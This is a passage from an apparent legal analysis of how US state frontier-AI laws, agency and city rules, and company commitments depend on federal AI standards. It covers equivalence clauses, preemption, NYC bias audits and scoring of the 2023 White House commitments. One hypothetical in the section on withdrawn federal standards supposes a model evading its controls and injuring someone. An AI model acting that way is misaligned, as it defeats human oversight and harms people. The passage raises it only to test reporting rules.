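These officials can recommend a new number, but only the legislature can enact it. New York's office may also write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting requirements, but a rule can't ordinarily override a number in a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law for this, saying it "lacks updateability". The group wants any federal law to let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

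California's review is the most useful of the three. Its Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. This is a cautious form of dynamic reference, because a federal change leads only to a recommendation, and lawmakers decide whether to act on it.

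New York and Illinois have no such instruction, so the three states' thresholds could diverge. Suppose Congress set a federal threshold of 10^27 operations without overriding state law, and California adopted it. A company training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations would then be a frontier developer in New York and Illinois but not in California.

Losing the federal update power made revisions slower, but it also protected the states from a Commerce Secretary who opposed the reporting rules and could have used that power to raise the threshold until it covered no existing model. Slow revision is still a real weakness in a field that moves this fast. Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right way to start with a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. But the threshold that determines which companies must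 be transparent is itself about the most prescriptive part of these laws.

### How an equivalence clause works

Suppose a federal agency required AI developers to report serious safety incidents to it within 10 days. California's law allows 15. Without an equivalence clause, a developer would have to file two reports on two schedules.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating the federal rule as an acceptable substitute. The office must first find that the rule's incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," the state's. The rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require anyone to send a report to California.

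Designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to the office that it intends to rely on the federal rule. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it follows the federal rule. The developer can revoke its declaration at any time and return to the state's procedure.

A developer that makes the declaration and then breaks the federal rule also violates California law. For example, if it reported an incident on day 12, it would miss the ten-day federal deadline and therefore violate state law, even though it would have met California's ordinary deadline. The federal option can therefore reduce a company's paperwork but increase its legal risk. However, SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer would face no fine under the act.

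If the federal agency later extended its deadline to 60 days, the rule would no longer be equivalent and the office would have to revoke its designation. Developers would go back to reporting to California within 15 days. The legislature would not need to act, because the state duty would have remained in the statute.

This arrangement also avoids most of the constitutional trouble with dynamic references. In *Brock*, the California Supreme Court accepted a procedure in which a state official examined federal controls and then made a separate state decision. The Office of Emergency Services has the same role here, and the legislature expressly gave it that power, as the Arizona court required in *Roberts*. The office could still create a problem by designating a federal rule "as amended", because later federal changes would then enter state law without anyone in California reviewing them.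 Designating a dated version would be safer.

### Where the three clauses differ

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the three clauses as sharing one basic structure. Their details matter a good deal when a federal standard changes.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The office may designate by regulation | The office may designate by regulation | The agency "shall designate" on its website |
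| State deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | On its face, the whole act |
| Special condition | None | Developers must send the state copies of their federal incident reports | The federal standard must also require independent audits |
| What ends a developer's reliance | Developer revokes its declaration, or the office revokes its designation | Same as California | Developer revokes its declaration |

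The hypothetical ten-day rule would qualify in California but almost certainly not in New York or Illinois, where developers have only 72 hours to report. A federal agency that wanted one report to satisfy all three states would have to match the shortest deadline, because the clauses don't recognize a federal standard more lenient than the state's own.

New York's requirement to send copies seems a clear improvement on California's text, because New York receives the incident report at the same time as the federal government. In California, a developer that relies on a federal standard may never tell the state about an incident, so the state could miss the events the law was meant to reveal.

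The Illinois clause offers companies broader relief but requires more of the federal standard. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the standard must match the state's duties on risk assessment, independent audits and incident reporting. A company that relies on such a standard is "deemed in compliance with this Act", which seems to include the law's whistleblower protections and the fees that large developers pay to fund its administration. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering only the risk framework, audits and incident reports. This narrower reading is more sensible, because the clause applies only "to the extent that" the company meets the federal standard, and a company can't meet whistleblower requirements that the standard doesn't contain. The Illinois legislature could have avoided the dispute by listing the sections it meant.

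Illinois also requires its agency to designate at least one federal document, while California and New York only permit their agencies to do so. If no document meets the conditions when the law takes effect, the Illinois agency can't meet that requirement without ignoring the conditions. It would presumably leave the list empty.

Only California's clause could have been in use by early December 2026, because the other two laws had not yet taken effect. On September 1, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a step state agencies would take in the future, and named no designated documents.

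### When the federal standard is withdrawn

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency adopts a 72-hour reporting rule with independent audits. The rule is strict enough that all three states designate it, and a large developer declares in each state that it is relying on the rule. In March 2029, a new federal administration rescinds the rule. In April, before any state has updated its designation, one of the developer's models evades its controls and injures someone.

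In California, the developer might argue that it can't violate a rescinded rule. The state could answer that the developer is protected only to the extent that it meets the designated standard, and a company that reports to nobody doesn't meet it. The state has the better argument, because the clause is meant to replace one report with another. A careful developer would revoke its declaration and report to California anyway, but the uncertainty would last until the office revoked its regulation, and state rulemaking can take months.

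New York's developers would face the same uncertainty. The state would at least have an early sign of trouble, because it would stop receiving copies of federal reports. But the duty to send copies covers only reports that the federal standard requires, so it gives the state no independent right to an April report.

The position in Illinois is worse because its act doesn't say, as California's and New York's do, that a developer's protection ends when the state revokes its designation of a federal standard. The Illinois agency must issue "updated guidance documents" on its website if a federal standard no longer qualifies, but the act lists only the developer's own revocation as ending its protection. A developer could therefore claim that it remains in compliance with the whole act until it chooses otherwise. The state would reply that a document removed from the website is no longer a "designated"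 one. The state's argument would probably succeed, but a company facing a $3 million penalty, the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation, would have good reason to test it.

Even so, an equivalence clause does less damage when it fails than an ordinary reference does. If the federal framework is withdrawn, the company loses an alternative way to comply and returns to a duty that the state wrote in full. The main harms are temporary confusion and the expense of changing procedures.

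A federal agency could also leave its rule in place but stop enforcing it. The designation would remain valid, since the clauses depend on what the federal document requires or states. A state attorney general could then still bring a case for breach of the federal standard.

### A voluntary and unpublished federal standard

A federal AI testing framework finished in August 2026 tests the limits of these clauses. In June, Trump signed an order that created a 30-day period in which national security agencies could examine the models with the strongest cyber capabilities before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official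 confirmed the framework was final.

Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Stan objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

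California and New York could recognize federal guidance even if it is voluntary, because their clauses cover guidance documents as well as laws and regulations, and they accept standards that a document merely "states". A developer could ignore voluntary guidance without breaking federal law. But once state officials had recognized the guidance and the developer had declared its reliance on it, departing from it would violate state law.

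The Illinois clause is harder to satisfy because it calls for a document that "requires" large developers to undergo independent audits, and a voluntary framework requires nothing in the ordinary sense. If the framework requires audits of companies that take part, the agency might argue that this is enough. In any case, testing by national security agencies would be a poor substitute for an Illinois audit, which examines whether the company has complied with its duties rather than what its model can do.

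The framework's subject matter is the bigger obstacle. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but all three clauses require standards for reporting critical safety incidents. A test before release may predict that a model could attack a power company, but it does not establish when the developer must report such an attack. Unless the unpublished text also includes reporting standards, no state can designate the framework, however rigorous its tests are.

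None of the three statutes requires a federal standard to be public, but it is hard to see how a state could designate a secret one in practice. California and New York would have to adopt a regulation, and people could not usefully comment on whether a text they had not seen was equivalent to state law. Even if officials read the standard in confidence and vouched for it, a developer without a copy could not rely on it, so the advantage Stan describes would extend to state law. And if a company broke the standard, the attorney general would have to prove in court what it required.

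A different Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would skip the official's judgment. Introduced in February, it would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published safety protocols and transparency reports. A developer could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by entering a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The state would not need a designation process, but no official would be responsible for checking whether the outside commitment was still adequate.

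### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

No drafting method protects a state law from being preempted, or displaced, by federal law. Preemption requires a federal statute, a valid regulation under one, or the Constitution itself, so a president cannot preempt a state law just by ordering it.

Trump signed EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. Most of it instructs federal agencies, and Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) examines each instruction. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to make states with disfavored laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes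 to "truthful" AI outputs, and White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Gibson Dunn, a law firm, expected the order to have limited effect. It found no existing federal statute that would preempt the main state AI laws, and a policy statement does not have the force of law. The firm also expected claims that the state laws interfere with interstate commerce to fail, especially after the Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in a 2023 case about pork production. The broadband program had about $20 billion available for all the states, which the firm considered too little to change policy in a state like California.

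That assessment is persuasive, but it may understate the effect a lawsuit can have before any court rules on the merits. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's case, which relied on an equal protection argument that the firm's alert had not discussed. That argument is harder to make against the California, New York and Illinois laws, because they regulate catastrophic risk, not discrimination.

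The part of the order most relevant to equivalence clauses told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Gibson Dunn doubted that the FCC could do this, since its main powers cover telecommunications services such as cell phone networks, which usually don't include AI products. But if the FCC issued the standard only as guidance, a state could designate it under its equivalence clause, provided it was as strict as the state's own. Complying with the federal standard could then substitute for meeting the state's requirements, which would remain in force.

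SB 53 yields to federal authority in some cases. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the provision. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A contract that barred a company from telling anyone outside the federal government about a certain incident could therefore override the duty to report it to California. Federal officials could create that exception without a new statute or a public rulemaking.

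### Equivalence clauses as a defense against preemption

Preemption is express when Congress bars states by statute from regulating something. It is implied when Congress has not done so but a court finds that state law conflicts with federal law, obstructs its purposes, or enters a field that Congress meant to occupy alone.

Morrison Foerster argues that equivalence clauses may make implied preemption less likely. A company would usually claim that it can't reasonably obey two sets of rules, or that the second set defeats Congress's aim of national uniformity. A state with an equivalence clause can answer that following the federal rules is enough. The clause removes much of the duplicated work and lets the state present its law as a supplement to the federal system.

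If the federal standard is as strict as the state's, the clause applies, but there was little conflict to begin with. The defense is weakest when Congress has deliberately chosen a more lenient standard, which is when the state would need it most. The state official can't designate that standard, so the company must still meet the stricter state duty. The company could then argue that the state was upsetting a balance Congress had struck, and that a state official should not decide whether Congress's standard is good enough.

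In California and New York, the clause also applies only to incident reporting. A federal law on risk frameworks could conflict with the state requirements to publish and follow one, and a designation under the clause would not resolve the conflict. Illinois comes closer to offering a full substitute, but its conditions are so demanding that a federal law might never meet them.

Enforcing federal standards through state law also risks preemption. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to break federal registration rules for immigrants. Arizona's law matched the federal rules, but Congress had left no room for state regulation in that field. If Congress similarly wanted only federal officials to police AI developers, making a federal breach a state violation would weaken the state's defense against preemption.

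Express preemption by Congress would make these questions moot. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from "crafting or enforcing" laws aimed at the development of AI models. The three frontier laws would very likely fall within that ban. The draft's disclosure rules might be the kind of federal standard that the equivalence clauses were written for, but no state could use those clauses to keep its law in force. According to Morrison Foerster, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law as of September 1.

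A temporary ban would suspend the state laws without repealing them, so they could apply again when it expired. But a ban on "crafting" laws might also prevent legislatures from revising them in the meantime. California's Department of Technology could recommend a better threshold every January, but lawmakers might be unable to adopt it. When the ban ended after three years, the state would resume enforcing its law with the old threshold.

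## State agency, insurance and city rules tied to federal guidance

Governors, state agencies and cities also borrow from federal AI documents, and most can do so without a legislative vote. A governor can quickly sign an order, and a technology office can post guidelines on its website. Officials can easily correct these rules when a federal source changes, but they can also easily forget to, because nobody has to vote on the rules again.

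Washington State Governor Jay Inslee's 2024 order on generative AI named two federal documents. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started, publishes policy templates for other governments to copy. State insurance regulators wrote a shared bulletin on insurers' use of AI. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software and relies on a federal form to identify the groups that auditors compare.

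| Instrument | What the federal document supplied | If the document disappears | Who can repair the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's order and guidelines | Principles, and a benchmark for vendors | The principles remain, but the benchmark is in doubt | The governor, or the technology agency for the guidelines |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Background and a checklist | Little changes | Each government that copied a template |
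| Insurance bulletin | An optional framework | Insurers use another one | Each state's insurance department |
| Local Law 144 | The groups to compare, and a model for the arithmetic | The groups are in dispute, but the arithmetic remains | The City Council, and perhaps the city agency that enforces the law |

None of these rules gets its legal force from EO 14110 or M-24-10. There doesn't seem to be a published count of which federal documents city and state AI policies cite, so it is hard to know how typical the four are. But binding references to the two Biden documents are probably rare. Both were short-lived and mainly instructed federal agencies, so the AI RMF is a much more natural choice for a state or city to cite.

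### Washington's order and guidelines

Washington Governor Jay Inslee signed Executive Order 24-01 on January 30, 2024, three months after Biden signed EO 14110. Inslee's order directed Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's technology agency, to write guidelines for buying and using generative AI. The guidelines had to "build on" the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and to require any vendor of a high-risk generative AI system to certify that its AI governance program was consistent with the AI RMF.

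The Blueprint was the less secure of the two sources. The White House published it in October 2022 as a nonbinding paper with five principles, covering safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. When the Trump administration replaced the White House website in January 2025, the Blueprint disappeared from it, although the National Archives kept a copy. WaTech's *Initial procurement guidelines for public sector procurement, deployment, and monitoring* (2024) links to the old address.

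Washington lost little else, because WaTech had written out eight guiding principles of its own. Seven of them cover the same topics as NIST's list of trustworthy traits, sometimes in nearly the same words. The eighth, on public benefit, includes letting people choose a human alternative where appropriate, which is also in the Blueprint. State employees can apply all eight without consulting either federal document.

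The state also wrote its own definition of a high-risk system. It covers generative AI that creates a high risk to people's "health and safety or fundamental rights", wording closer to the European Union's AI Act than to the Blueprint. WaTech's reference list includes a Canadian directive and toolkits from the World Economic Forum, but neither EO 14110 nor M-24-10.

The vendor certification depends more heavily on NIST. Inslee did not specify an edition of the AI RMF or, unlike the legislators in Colorado, Texas and Montana, an alternative to it. If NIST withdrew the framework, the state would probably keep accepting programs based on the 2023 edition, since nothing in the requirement limits it to a framework in force. A revision could cause more trouble, because a vendor that had certified its program against the 2023 edition would not know whether the certification still counted. WaTech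 could settle that in its guidelines, but dropping the certification requirement would take a new order from the governor.

When WaTech published its guidelines in September 2024, they relied on and linked to a draft of NIST's Generative AI Profile, although NIST had released the final version in July. Presumably someone wrote the passage in the spring and nobody checked it again. Such neglect is likely to affect far more agency guidelines than any presidential revocation does.

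WaTech's *Governor's Executive Order on Generative AI*, a web page collecting the documents produced under the order, lists the guidelines without mentioning the change in federal policy. The state has since added a broader AI policy. In an undated draft, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, WaTech told agencies to follow the state's own AI principles and consider the procurement guidelines. The final version, *DATA-04 AI Policy* (2025), requires agencies to have processes to "identify, assess, and manage" AI risks. Because this requirement is not tied to a named framework, federal officials cannot weaken it, but it also gives agencies less guidance. WaTech set a review date of December 11, 2028 for the policy, whereas in the 2024 guidelines it had said only that it might update them.

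In the same month, the Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) recommended that the state rely more on NIST, in a section headed "Adopt NIST Ethical AI Principles". According to Summit Law Group's *Washington's AI Task Force Interim Report Explained*, the task force wants the state to formally adopt the AI RMF as its guiding principles for developing, deploying and overseeing AI. WaTech's existing fairness principle says that AI should support communities "historically marginalized", and the White House's instruction to cut diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF does not affect it. Washington would lose that protection if it replaced its own principles with a reference to whatever NIST currently publishes.

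Other state documents cite Inslee's order in turn. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees* cites it as background and gives unions time to review uses of generative AI that would significantly affect their members. A rule can therefore be linked indirectly to a federal document that its drafters never read. The indirect link does no harm here because the directive sets out its own requirements.

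In March 2026, California Governor Newsom directed state agencies to recommend AI safety requirements for state contractors covering illegal content, bias, civil rights and free speech, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Developing these requirements takes more work than asking vendors to certify that they follow NIST. But if the agencies write the requirements out in full, a change in federal guidance won't alter what a contractor has to do.

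### The GovAI Coalition's templates

The GovAI Coalition began because San José's privacy staff, like staff at other agencies, could not get vendors to explain how their products used data. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting in early November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. On March 13, 2024, the coalition published its first templates, including an AI policy and a "FactSheet" for information about AI products. OMB issued M-24-10 fifteen days later, so these templates could not have borrowed from the finished memo.

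The GovAI Coalition's *Annual Report for 2025* gives its members links to the AI RMF and to OMB's November 2023 announcement of draft guidance under EO 14110. The reference to the draft is very weak because no city's duties depend on it. A reader who follows the link to the old White House address loses only some background.

San José staff used NIST's AI RMF as a checklist to find gaps in the city's existing practices. They recommended a formal citywide policy, employee training, a way for users to give feedback, and proper evaluation of systems already in use. If NIST withdrew the framework, that review would still stand.

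San José's AI policy goes well beyond what NIST suggests. *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, describes required reviews, technical documentation and immediate reporting of harmful incidents. The city also bans real-time biometric identification, emotion analysis and social scoring. NIST's AI RMF bans nothing, so these strictest parts of the policy must have come from elsewhere.

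A template's publisher can't correct the copies that local governments have adopted. The coalition has updated its policy template, and Digital Government Hub's *San Jose AI Policy Template* (2025) describes a version with defined roles, prohibited uses and human oversight requirements. A county that adopted the 2024 template keeps that text, including any dead links, until someone there edits it. But having separate copies also protects counties, because no federal official can change dozens of local policies by withdrawing one document.

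### The insurance regulators' bulletin

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organization of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It has no force in a state until that state's insurance department issues it. About half the states had issued it by 2025, some with changes.

The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written program for using AI responsibly, and warns that regulators may ask to see it during an examination. Insurers may base the program wholly or partly on an outside framework "such as" NIST's AI RMF, Version 1.0. The regulators' authority comes from state laws that already prohibit unfair trade practices, unfair handling of claims and discriminatory rates. The regulators also wrote their own definitions, so NIST supplies only an optional method.

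With this wording, an insurance department would not have to reissue its bulletin if NIST withdrew or revised the AI RMF. If NIST withdrew it, insurers would still need a program but could use any other suitable framework. If NIST published a new edition, "Version 1.0" would remain the named example, and the words "such as" would allow insurers to use the new one. The drawback is that an insurer's program is harder to judge when the regulator has not committed to a particular standard. An examiner who thinks a program is inadequate has to show why under the state's general insurance law.

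### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city took both the groups that auditors compare and the method of comparison from federal sources. It cited a federal rule to define the groups but wrote out the calculation in its own rules.

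The New York City Administrative Code (2021) requires the audit to test the tool's effect on people in "any component 1 category required to be reported by employers" under a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1602.7. That regulation requires companies to file the EEO-1 form with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Companies with at least 100 employees use the form to report each year how many people of each sex, race and ethnicity they employ (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

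The arithmetic appears in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, an auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, a résumé screener selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%, and 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%. White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

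The choice of groups greatly affects an audit's results. In the same example, the ratio for women compared with men is 0.98, which is nearly even. The lowest ratio for any race or ethnicity is 0.84. When the auditor combines sex with race and ethnicity, and leaves out groups with less than 2% of the applicants, the lowest ratio is 0.81, for Black men. An employer that could choose its own groups could publish only the 0.98 ratio.

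### The two federal sources behind the audit

The department described its calculations as "consistent with" the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact on a group. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" produces a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. The city did not adopt the four-fifths threshold, and its audit rules set no other minimum.

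The guidelines may not last much longer. They were still in force in spring 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). In June, the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

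The EEOC has its own plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026). The EEOC said the rescission would not affect how the other agencies interpret the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review.

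Rescinding the guidelines would not change a New York audit, because the formula is in the city's own rules and the guidelines appear only in the explanation printed before them. Employers would still have to calculate the result, but they would lose a familiar federal benchmark for deciding whether 0.84 is a good one.

The reference to the EEO-1 form is much more vulnerable. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the form and five similar reports, and removing the regulation that the city's law cites. In its Federal Register notice, the commission argued that collecting this data from every large employer may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and is unnecessary for enforcement. By mid-August the proposal had drawn 1,483 comments. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the vote did not itself end the form.

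If the EEOC carries out the proposal, an employer could argue that no category is "required to be reported" any longer, so the audit has nothing to test. This argument is stronger than a company's argument against a rule that merely cites a revoked order, because the city's wording seems to describe a federal duty that is still in force. But the city could reply that a citation to a numbered regulation is specific and therefore static. A court would also hesitate to conclude that the City Council had required annual audits with nothing to test. The city should win, but some employers would probably use the uncertainty to delay their audits first.

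Even under a static reading, an auditor in 2028 would need to find the version of the form that applied in 2021. The regulation tells companies to file the form, but the categories are in the form itself, and the EEOC has usually changed them through paperwork notices instead of amending the regulation. In 1966, employers reported only four "minority" groups by race or ethnicity. The commission later extended the form to all employees, and in 2005 it announced a category for people of two or more races. The city's rules print the current categories in their examples, which is good evidence of what the city meant.

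The City Council could solve the problem by listing the categories in the law. The department might be able to do so sooner by rule, because the law says that an audit must include but "not be limited to" the federal categories, so adding a list would supplement the law without contradicting it. The department took six and a half months and held two public hearings between its first proposed rules and the final ones, so it would do well to start before the EEOC finishes.

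Two other states have already fixed the same weakness in their workforce reporting laws. Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC Moves to End EEO Reporting* (2026) notes that California and Illinois amended their laws in 2025 to remove any reliance on the federal reports. Massachusetts did not, and employers covered by its salary transparency law may have nothing to file on the February 1 deadline. The Massachusetts law is harder to rescue than New York's because it calls for a copy of a federal report. A court can look up an old list of categories, but it can't make employers hand over a report they never had to prepare.

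New York City chose a safer method for its new pay reports. They are modeled on "Component 2", a section of the EEO-1 form that collected pay data for 2017 and 2018 before the EEOC dropped it. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a city agency may modify the reports. Because the city took responsibility for maintaining its own version, it could copy the section even though the EEOC had dropped it.

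For now, poor enforcement weakens Local Law 144 more than anything the EEOC has done. In an audit, the New York State comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how the department handled complaints and checked employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller did so months before the EEOC proposed to end the form. Listing the categories in the law would be worthwhile, but it would not fix the city's enforcement.

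### Kansas's rule for city ordinances

Cities have long adopted outside documents by name, especially building and fire codes. The Kansas Legislature's *Amendment of standard, code or ordinance by sponsor after incorporation by references* (2023), section 12-3012 of the state code, covers what happens when those documents change. The rule dates from 1959 and treats outside standards and state law in opposite ways.

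| What the city adopted | What changes | Effect on the ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| A standard or model code | Its sponsor amends it or publishes a new edition | The city keeps the old text until it repeals the ordinance or adopts a later edition |
| A state statute or regulation | The state amends it | The adopted text stops applying until the city adopts it again |
| A federal regulation or executive order | Federal officials amend or revoke it | Not clearly covered |

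Suppose a Kansas city passes an ordinance requiring its vendors to follow the AI RMF. The framework is plausibly a "standard", and NIST is its sponsoring agency, so a new edition would not affect the vendors' duties. Although the statute does not mention withdrawal, it keeps the ordinance and the adopted text in effect until the city acts, which suggests the duty would survive a withdrawal too.

Suppose the city took its definition of AI from a Kansas statute. If the legislature later corrected a minor error in that section, the definition would stop applying in the city. The vendors would still have a framework to follow, but the ordinance would no longer define the systems it covered. The city would have to adopt the corrected section to restore the definition, so a Kansas city needs to watch the state legislature more closely than NIST. Kansas legislators presumably preferred a gap in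 a city's rules to a city enforcing an outdated version of state law.

A reference to a federal regulation, like the one New York makes, fits neither half of the statute. The provision on regulations covers only state regulations, and a statute "amended by the legislature" most naturally means a Kansas statute. A federal reporting rule also isn't much like a model code. A judge would probably have to rely on the reference canon.

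The Kansas rule also applies only to ordinances. An internal AI policy that a city manager issues without a council vote has neither the protection for outside standards nor the automatic lapse for state law. If the policy tells staff to follow "the NIST framework", the manager has to decide which edition that means.

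## Company policies, contracts and the legal standard of care

Companies use the same undated phrase in their own documents, usually without any law requiring it. For example, a bank's AI policy, a software contract or a developer's website may include a promise to follow "the NIST framework". NIST can't enforce such a promise, because the AI RMF is voluntary and NIST is not a regulator, but others sometimes can, depending on how the company took on the duty.

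| Source of the duty | Who can hold the company to it | Effect of a change of administration |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Watchdogs and customers, or a consumer protection agency if the statement misled people | The promise remains, but the officials who asked for it leave |
| Internal policy | Management and the board, or a state whose law makes the company follow its policy | None, unless the company rewrites the policy |
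| Contract | The other party | None between private companies, but in a federal contract the administration is the other party |
| Reasonable care | An injured person who sues | None directly, though a deleted passage gives the company an argument |

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023, three months before Biden signed EO 14110, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

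The companies promised to red-team their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities. They also promised to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research harms such as bias and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

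The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Neither the end of Biden's term nor the revocation of EO 14110 met that condition. But the wording is loose enough that a company could argue its promise on public reporting has at least partly expired, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information. A court is unlikely to settle the question, because the commitments gave nobody a right to sue.

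The scope of the commitments was also uncertain. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model released since, but if the frontier moves, they cover a company's new model only when it is more powerful than everyone else's. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

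### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

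The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Companies may have been doing more than they disclosed, since describing security measures in detail can help a thief. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

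Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company that kept the others without saying so publicly would have scored badly. A score of 53.3% therefore doesn't mean that companies kept about half their promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider public evidence a fair test of a public promise. They blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor what companies did.

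The researchers used information available by December 31, 2024, three weeks before Trump took office. The change of administration therefore does not explain what the companies had failed to do or disclose by then.

### What companies did after January 2025

Several technology companies confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Trump could not revoke these commitments because they were the companies' own statements.

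Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its Transparency Hub, the web page where it tracks its voluntary promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion, and the press covered it in early March 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix.

By August 28, 2025, Anthropic had restored the 2023 White House commitments to the page, listing them fourth of eight. The page links many of the company's practices to the commitments behind them, repeatedly citing a G7 code of conduct and pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul, but never the White House commitments. This may be because the documents overlap, since Anthropic says their core requirements are much alike.

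There is no evidence that Anthropic tested or secured its models differently while the list was missing. It is more troubling that the company could edit the only convenient record of its promise, and that the public discovery and correction depended on an outside group happening to check.

Consumer protection law is a more effective way to enforce public promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers. The FTC has to show that a company misled people about something that mattered to them, for example by advertising safety tests it never ran, so a broken promise does not automatically count as deception. A company that deletes a promise it no longer intends to keep reduces its legal risk, because new customers won't read it, but the company may still be liable for what earlier customers read.

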